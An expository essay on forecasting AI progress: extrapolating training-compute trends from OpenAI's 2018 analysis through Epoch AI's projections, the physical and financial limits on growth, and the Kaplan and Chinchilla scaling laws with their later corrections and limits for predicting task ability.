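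The estimated chance that the trend ends within two years depends on the chosen distribution and starting date. Alexander says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median of his distribution, and the mean is infinite. A Pareto distribution with a mean of seven more years would give a chance of about 40%. Keeping his original distribution but dating the trend from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would give 12.5%.

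People also probably don't observe trends at random moments. They rarely plot one until it has run long enough to be impressive, so forecasters tend to encounter trends later than the derivation assumes. The time remaining is therefore probably shorter than the formula's estimate.

Alexander was responding to the common objection that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, is a detailed version of that objection. Bacteria multiply exponentially until they reach the edge of the dish, and the writer expects AI to hit similar limits on computing power, algorithms, data and the speed of real-world experiments. Reaching any one of these limits would be enough to stop exponential growth. The writer expects this to happen at roughly the level of human knowledge, because AI models learn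 from what people have written. One commenter agreed that AI progress will follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. They disagreed only about where progress will level off, which can't be inferred from the general rule that exponentials become S-curves.

Alexander likewise accepts that all exponentials end but argues that they need not end when someone happens to be analyzing them. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar construction, but both trends continued for years. His third example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons. Early data rarely show where a trend will level off, so his argument is sound. His examples are weaker evidence about how often trends continue, because he chose them as famous mistakes. Someone could also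 list trends that forecasters wrongly expected to continue, such as the rise in processor clock speed.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for people who know nothing about what drives a trend, and says that understanding the process is a better guide. The difference can be large, as it was for clock speeds. By 2001 they had been rising exponentially for about thirty years, so Lindy's law would have put the chance of the trend breaking within three years at 9%. But the roadmap's own power limits already conflicted with its clock speed forecast, and the trend broke around 2004.

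## Growth in the computing power used to train AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. Outsiders can measure few inputs to AI progress, but they can often estimate this one from a model's published design or from the chips its developers used. Forecasters have made two notable extrapolations of training compute since 2018. The first soon proved far too high, and the second has so far been too low.

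The first estimate came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, preserves an earlier version that gave 3.5 months and compared this growth with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The corrected version used a doubling time of two years, which would have produced a 7-fold increase.

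### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The analysis centers on OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. AlexNet is a program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero is a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. The chart shows training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet and about 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero.

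OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. Where a paper described the model fully, it counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of that speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three. An error of that size is at most 1.6 doublings, and the trend covers about 18, so measurement error hardly affects its slope.

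The choice of models matters more, because OpenAI plotted well-known results that took a lot of compute for their time, and many important results took little. The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. The trend therefore describes the largest projects rather than AI research in general.

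### When would the money run out?

OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually but thought it could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years.

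*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), published within two months of the analysis, estimated how soon such runs would become unaffordable. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, but the price of a given amount of computation took 4 to 12 years to fall to a tenth, so most of the growth had to come from spending. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government $200 billion, or 1% of national output. His formula contains a small error, and the correct range for a tenfold rise is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, so spending would reach these limits slightly sooner than he calculated.

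Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, written at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They used Google's rental rates for its AI chips to estimate what continuing the trend would cost. The table shows when the trend would reach various limits according to each analysis.

| Limit on a single training run | Expected date |
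|---|---|
| Largest company research budgets, $20 billion (Carey) | 2022 to early 2023 |
| 1% of US output, $200 billion (Carey) | 2023 to 2024 |
| Cost of finding the Higgs boson, $13 billion (Lohn and Musser) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program at the same share of today's output, $450 billion (Lohn and Musser) | October 2024 |
| Every AI chip in every data center for three years (Lohn and Musser) | December 2025 |
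| The entire US economy (Lohn and Musser) | June 2026 |

These dates depend little on the exact assumptions. Lohn and Musser found that the last date would move only to May 2027 if the computation available per dollar doubled every two years. Their estimate that 35 million AI chips enter data centers each year was very rough, and they admitted it was probably too high. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI data, later estimated that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold about 2.7 million of its H100 and H200 models in 2024. But when a quantity grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in a limit changes the date when it reaches that limit by only one year. Limits on slower trends are harder to date because the same error moves the date further, by two and a half years for a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year and by more than six years for one that doubles every two years.

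Lohn and Musser also described a technical obstacle that they considered arguably the main barrier to larger models. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers divide each one among many chips that constantly exchange results. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in 2021, occupied 280 chips. As the number of chips grows, each chip spends more time waiting for data from the others.

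### The trend after 2018

If the computing power used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have grown some 300-million-fold in eight years, or about 28 doublings. A training run in October 2025 would then have used about 5 × 10³¹ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 100,000. Even with 700,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed, the extrapolated run would take about 2,800 years.

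Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so someone may have completed a larger run than Grok 4's by now. But even a run a hundred times as large would still be a thousand times too small.

Starting the forecast from AlphaGo Zero makes it look worse, because AlphaGo Zero lay well above the fitted line. According to Lohn and Musser, the line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Extending it to October 2025 gives about 9 × 10²⁹ operations, which is still almost 2,000 times Grok 4's total. The line reached Grok 4's total in September 2022, less than three years before the model came out. The trend is so steep that a forecast that is a few years early overstates the amount of computing power by a factor of a thousand or more.

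Growth fell below OpenAI's fitted line soon after OpenAI published it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. The fitted line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days by then. Lohn and Musser estimated that training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million if the chips always ran at top speed, and considered $4.6 million more likely. That was thousands of times less than Carey's limit for a company. Carey's dates were correct as upper bounds, which is what he had called them, but growth slowed well before anyone ran out of money, because nobody had yet chosen to spend that much.

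Newer data also reduced the estimate of past growth. In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to a larger set of notable models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the deep learning era began around 2010, and about every 20 months before that. The six-month figure is based on a different selection of models and a longer period than OpenAI's estimate, and the choice of endpoint alone makes a large difference. A line from AlexNet to GPT-3 has a doubling time of about 4.8 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4.

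Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on ever larger training runs. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also described slower growth in compute at the start of the 2020s. Growth did stay below OpenAI's rate, but Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold in five years, or one doubling every 5.8 months. Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend was unsustainable but underestimated how fast compute would grow after it ended.

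### A forecast with a built-in slowdown

In the same 2022 analysis, Epoch AI's researchers assumed that the fast growth would end, and treated the date as uncertain. They repeated Carey's calculation with their slower growth rate and got three scenarios, which depended on how quickly computation became cheaper:

- With slow progress in hardware, the six-month doubling could last about 8 more years. The researchers gave this a weight of 75%.
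- With moderate progress, it could last about 12 years (20%).
- With fast progress and much better specialized chips, it could last about 18 years (5%).

After that, growth would return to roughly the old 20-month doubling. The model made this change gradually, by combining the fast growth rate g₁ and the slow one g₂ into

g = g₁^w · g₂^(1−w)

where the weight w starts at 1 in 2022, falls to about 0.6 at the chosen date and later approaches zero. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different dates and growth rates. They called the results projections rather than predictions, because they wanted to know what past trends implied, not to give their best overall guess.

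| Year | Median for the largest run | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ |

Grok 4's estimated compute was about six times the forecast's median for 2025 and well above the top of its range. It had already reached the bottom of the range for 2030. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since Grok 4 came out in the middle of the year. But compute had also grown somewhat faster than doubling every six months, while the forecasting model assumed that growth would start to slow immediately after 2022. A sixfold error over three years is still far smaller than the error from extending OpenAI's trend line. The forecast's error came from the same bias toward an early slowdown that affected the chip roadmap's dates and the projections for solar power.

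### Spending, computation per dollar and training time

The compute of a training run is a product of several factors:

training compute = spending on chips × top speed per dollar × share of top speed achieved × training time

According to a later addition to OpenAI's analysis, the compute used in notable AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. That is roughly the pace of Moore's law, so cheaper computation can explain nearly all of the growth, with little increase in spending. Moore likewise divided the growth in components per chip among its causes.

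After 2012, the main cause of growth in training compute changed. Readers can compare AlexNet with Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, using OpenAI's published calculations.

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400× | 8.6 |
| Speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7× | 1.4 |
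| Training time (days) | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1× | 2.3 |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 0.0058 | 31 | about 5,400× | 12.4 |

About 70% of the doublings came from using more chips, and only 11% from faster ones. The number of chips could increase so quickly partly because the small networks trained separately and exchanged little information. This is an extreme case, since other projects could not divide their work as easily. But OpenAI also named more parallel chips and a willingness to pay for them as the main causes of the whole trend.

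Spending is still the largest factor. Epoch AI reports that Brockman testified OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. If spending triples while capacity quadruples, each dollar buys about a third more computation than the year before, and spending accounts for nearly 80% of the growth. If spending then stayed level, the capacity bought each year would double about every 2.4 years instead of every six months. These figures include compute for running models as well as training them, so they only approximate the sources of growth in training compute.

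Part of the improvement in computation per dollar also has a limit. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020 performed only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Training became two to three times faster mainly because chips began to store numbers with fewer digits. GPT-3's training used 16 bits per number instead of the standard 32, and Epoch AI reports that leading companies now widely train with 8. Like the wasted space on Moore's early chips, this source of growth is limited, because developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times before too little information remains.

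Training time also has a limit. Runs have grown from a few days for AlexNet to several months, which helped raise compute. But a developer who starts a run of several years will finish after one who waits for better chips, so longer training cannot keep raising compute at the same rate.

### Power, chips, data and delay

A 2024 Epoch AI report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated that the largest training run four physical constraints would allow by the end of the decade is about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4 to reach that total, so if the estimate is right, the fivefold annual trend has to slow before 2030.

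Electric power was the tightest constraint. The report considered single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Developers could do larger runs by linking sites in several regions. Making processors was less difficult than packaging them with enough fast memory, but the report still expected enough chips for a run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations.

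The estimate for data was the most uncertain, from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³², because nobody knew how much images, video and machine-written text could add to human writing. The last constraint, delay between chips, set the highest limit, at 3 × 10³⁰ or more. Training happens in successive steps, and signals must cross the whole network of chips during each one, so a very large model can complete only a limited number of steps in a few months. Lohn and Musser had considered communication between chips the most serious barrier, but engineers have since trained models on far larger groups of chips.

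Power also limits the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates AI's power capacity by adding up the maximum power of all the AI chips sold, then multiplying by 2.5 to include cooling, networking and other equipment. In 2026 the total was comparable to the peak demand of New York State, about 31 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If computing capacity keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, its recent rate, and the work chips do per watt grows 1.5-fold a year, AI would need nearly 500 gigawatts after five years, about as much as the entire United States now uses on average. This rough calculation suggests that either capacity growth will slow within about five years or chips' efficiency will have to improve much faster.

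### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A company may also choose not to make its next model larger. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5 reportedly took less training compute, though OpenAI has not published either figure. OpenAI had probably found a better use for its chips. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that learned mostly by predicting text, while GPT-5 was probably smaller and received more training in solving problems by trial and error.

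GPT-5 did not take more training compute than OpenAI's previous flagship model, so a forecast that every new flagship would take more than the last would have been wrong. The trend in the largest training runs still continued with xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier. A pause at one company is therefore weak evidence of a break in the industry's trend. Training compute can also stop being a reliable guide to which model is best, depending on how much extra compute improves performance.

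### Computing capacity in 2026

Several other series now describe the growth of AI computing, and their rates differ by a factor of two.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6× | 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
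| Total computing power of AI chips | latest year | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | latest year | 4.6× | 5 months |
| Largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest language model training runs | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |

The first two rows measure new chips. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia met that demand with its new H100. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

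The total includes chips from earlier years, so it responds to changes in sales with a delay. There were few AI chips in 2022, so the surge in sales multiplied their number quickly and raised the average growth since then to 3.3-fold a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will eventually slow to the same rate, and in the latest year it was already close. Extrapolating the average since 2022 would miss this slowdown.

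To compare different chips, the institute usually counts how many 8-bit operations each can perform and converts the total into an equivalent number of H100s. But chips running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also spend much of their time moving data from memory and between chips, and newer chips are much better at both. Li therefore found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as the count of operations. The 4.6-fold figure thus does not mean that developers could train models 4.6 times as large.

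The largest data centers have grown faster than the industry because companies have concentrated more of their chips at single sites. Epoch AI estimates that the largest in August 2024, a Google site in Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. By June 2025 the largest was a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, with the equivalent of 300,000. That site later reached about 700,000, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

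A data center with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, running at 40% of its top 8-bit speed, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is ten times the number used to train Grok 4, and roughly what the largest training run would use at the end of 2026 if the total grew fivefold a year. Enough hardware therefore exists to stay on the trend, though no public estimate shows that anyone has used it for a run this large.

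The leading developers are also taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Their growing share helps explain how the largest training runs could grow faster than the total supply of computation, but it cannot keep growing indefinitely. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while total capacity grows 2.5-fold, and runs do not become longer, its share of the total will double every year. Starting from 1% of the world's AI chips today, the largest run would need all of them in less than seven years.

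## Neural scaling laws

Growth in training compute matters only to the extent that it makes models better. A neural scaling law describes part of that connection. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and training compute.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. At a loss of 1.94 nats, the model typically gives that token a probability of e^(−1.94), or about one in seven.

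The formula has no variable for time. It can predict the loss of a run with ten times the compute, but not when a developer will pay for that run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, counts scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal". The evidence supports this well for loss, but much less well for what models can do.

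### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

loss ∝ size^(−0.076)

loss ∝ data^(−0.095)

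loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the result by the same percentage, so the plot is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11%.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as only C^0.27. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then trained even larger models on about the same amount of text.

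Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their formulas had to fail. Under their division of compute, data grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The two curves crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. The researchers conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance at that point.

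GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute within months, and Grok 4 later used nearly 600 times as much, yet models kept improving. The conflict came mainly from the advice on data. If data grows with the square root of compute instead, the lowest loss the data allows falls as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the predicted loss, and the conflict nearly disappears. The chip roadmap's clock speed tables contained a similar conflict, and the trend did break in that case. When two forecasts conflict, at least one must be wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which.

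### The revision of 2022

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they followed models of fixed sizes through training and noted which one had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes with each. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

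L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The table shows how each estimate would divide a tenfold increase in compute.

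| Estimate | Best size grows as | Increase in parameters | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed sizes | C^0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula | C^0.46 | 2.9× | 3.5× |

By the new estimates, the largest models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. A model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. To test the estimates, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was also trained with a better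 optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), so the division of compute was not the only difference between the two models.

In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla beat that score in March 2022 without using more compute than its predecessor, so a forecast based on compute alone would also have missed this gain.

Developers often train a small model on much more text than these estimates recommend, because a small model costs less to run. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that the loss of such models is also predictable.

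### Errors in both studies

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team erred by using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting one feature at a time, in more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. The first result is near 0.88, the 2020 estimate before Kaplan's team adjusted it to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each step.

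| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Recreation of the 2020 study | 0.86 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.70 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 |

The schedule made little difference. The other three corrections accounted for nearly all of the gap, and the problems they fixed were worst in small models. Leaving out the last layer undercounted the computation by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises, was so long that small models had to train on extra text to finish it. A batch size that suited large models left small ones with only a few hundred training steps.

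Errors at the small end of the data changed the slope of the fitted line, and the advice for large models came from extending that line. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) supports this with a different method. It starts from Chinchilla's formula, leaves out the parameters that Kaplan's team left out, uses only the small model sizes they used, and gets an exponent close to 0.73.

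The 2022 study contained a mistake as well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) recovered 240 of the study's data points from the colors in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original values fit the data poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although DeepMind had used 20 and its first two methods also supported about 20. The refitted values, E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, agree with the ratio of 20.

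DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow range for the exponent in the table's last row, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate, raising the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

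The main advice, to increase model size and training data equally, survived because two other methods supported it. Many other scaling laws are harder to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, found that over half the papers it examined give little or no information about how the researchers fitted their curves.

### From compute to calendar time

When a developer divides compute in the best way, the size and data penalties shrink together. Their sum, the reducible part of the loss, is then proportional to

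C^(−ab/(a+b))

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent is −0.154. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 30%. With the refitted values, the reduction is 34%.

The total loss falls much less. The published formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.94 nats, of which only 0.25 is reducible, so cutting that part by 30% lowers the total by 4%, to about 1.86. Kaplan's law has no irreducible term E, so it predicts an 11% cut from tenfold compute at every scale. The two laws predict about the same cut when the reducible part is about 1 nat, as it may be for a small model, and diverge as loss approaches E. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that omit E find a compute exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan's did. Such a formula can fit the available runs well and still overestimate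 the gains from much larger ones.

To convert the law into progress per year, a forecaster needs an annual growth rate for compute. The table combines the published exponents with sixfold annual growth (the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest language models) and 2.5-fold annual growth (the recent rate for AI chip sales).

| Growth in compute per year | Yearly cut in reducible loss | Reducible loss left after 5 years | Time to halve it |
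|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 24% | 25% | 2.5 years |
| 2.5× | 13% | 49% | 4.9 years |

Suppose compute grows sixfold a year for three years and 2.5-fold a year after that. If the scaling law holds, every model lies on the same curve in a plot of loss against compute, but a plot of loss against time shows yearly progress dropping by almost half in the fourth year. This slowdown is therefore not evidence that the scaling law has failed, and forecasters can't assume that yearly progress will continue at the same pace just because the law holds.

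### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful extrapolation of a scaling law. OpenAI fitted the law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code. The prediction was accurate, though OpenAI shows this in a chart without giving the size of the error. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes nearly six years.

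More recent papers report how far off their predictions were. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to models trained on particle collision data, then predicted the losses of five models trained later with up to 113 times as much compute. All five predictions were within 1% of the actual loss.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi, a set of language model training runs by Held and the Marin Community. The largest run used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The Delphi team's own advance forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats on seven large runs, while a standard Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149. Under the published Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale reduces loss by only about 0.07 nats. Delphi measures loss on different text, so the comparison is loose, but an error of 0.149 nats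 could easily hide the effect of tenfold compute. Good forecasts of loss are possible, but they depend on a carefully chosen method and a consistent set of training runs.

Errors also grow the further a trend is extrapolated, as they do in forecasts of technology costs. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explains 99.5% of the variation in one dataset, yet its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses simulated runs to show the effect of a slightly wrong exponent. It also warns that a change in the data or the optimizer can change the curve itself.

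### Curves that bend

Hoffmann and colleagues found that their scaling trend curved slightly. Lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs had different slopes.

Other curves bend far more. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws with bends between them. With one bend it is

y = E + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

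Here y is the error, x is the quantity that grows, d is the location of the bend, c₁ is the change in slope and f sets how gradual the bend is. This formula gave the most accurate extrapolations of the five compared for 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. With enough bends it can match almost any smooth curve, so its accuracy on unseen data is more convincing than its close fit to known data.

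The formula still could not predict a sharp bend in advance. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and varied the number of training examples. At about 415 examples, the error began to fall much more steeply. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even with noiseless simulated data, they needed points up to 415 examples, so more precise measurements at small scale would not have helped. Similarly, perfect early data cannot reveal the ceiling of an S-curve whose damping starts late.

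In this case the bend was an improvement. A forecaster who extended the early line would have been too pessimistic.

### From loss to tasks

People who use models to write programs or answer questions care about loss only as a guide to how well models do those tasks. As early as 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like no progress on the task, followed by a sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a similar pattern in real models, whose scores on some tasks began to rise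 only after loss fell below a certain level.

Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI did predict one measure of its ability, which was its success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's success on each group from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It reports that the predictions were accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems because the method needs a success rate for each small model, which can't be estimated if the model never solves the problem.

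Some trends even reversed. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether models can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that in most cases no predictable law linked a model's loss to its performance on a given task, even with the training and test text held fixed. A trend that held in one experimental setup sometimes disappeared in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that performance scales reliably on only 39% of tasks.

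Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* predicted average error across many tasks but left individual tasks to future work. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their designs differ. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide within one family of models, but a poor way to compare models from different developers, who use different data, or to predict when a model will first be able to do a particular task.

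### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

The 2020 and 2022 laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and they let models compute for longer before answering. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of either practice.

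Caballero and colleagues fitted their bent curves to results from reinforcement learning in several games, including Connect Four, and to the effect of extra computation at run time. The curves predicted the unseen points well, but the systems tested were small.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how language models' scores rise with training. It fitted S-curves, since a score cannot exceed 100%, and found that some training methods level off at lower scores than others. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run accurately predicted its score at 100,000 hours. This twofold extrapolation is much weaker evidence than the 10,000-fold forecast of GPT-4's loss.

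OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on a difficult US mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, both for training and for answering. It solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Scaling laws for pretraining could not have predicted that jump, because it came from a change of method.

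### Tasks that models cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) uses this jump to argue that extrapolation systematically underestimates AI. He accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks models can already do to some degree. But tasks they cannot do at all have no trend to extend, so forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of present AI.

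One of Erdil's examples is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. It omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, which were among the most prominent uses of AI nine years later. Another is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He based it on the tasks that language models could affect at the time. Erdil thinks this is a fair estimate for slightly better language models, but not for AI systems that can do new kinds of work.

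Like Alexander, he chose his examples after the fact. But the 15 hardest HumanEval problems show that the underlying difficulty is real, because a success rate that stays at zero gives no trend to extrapolate.

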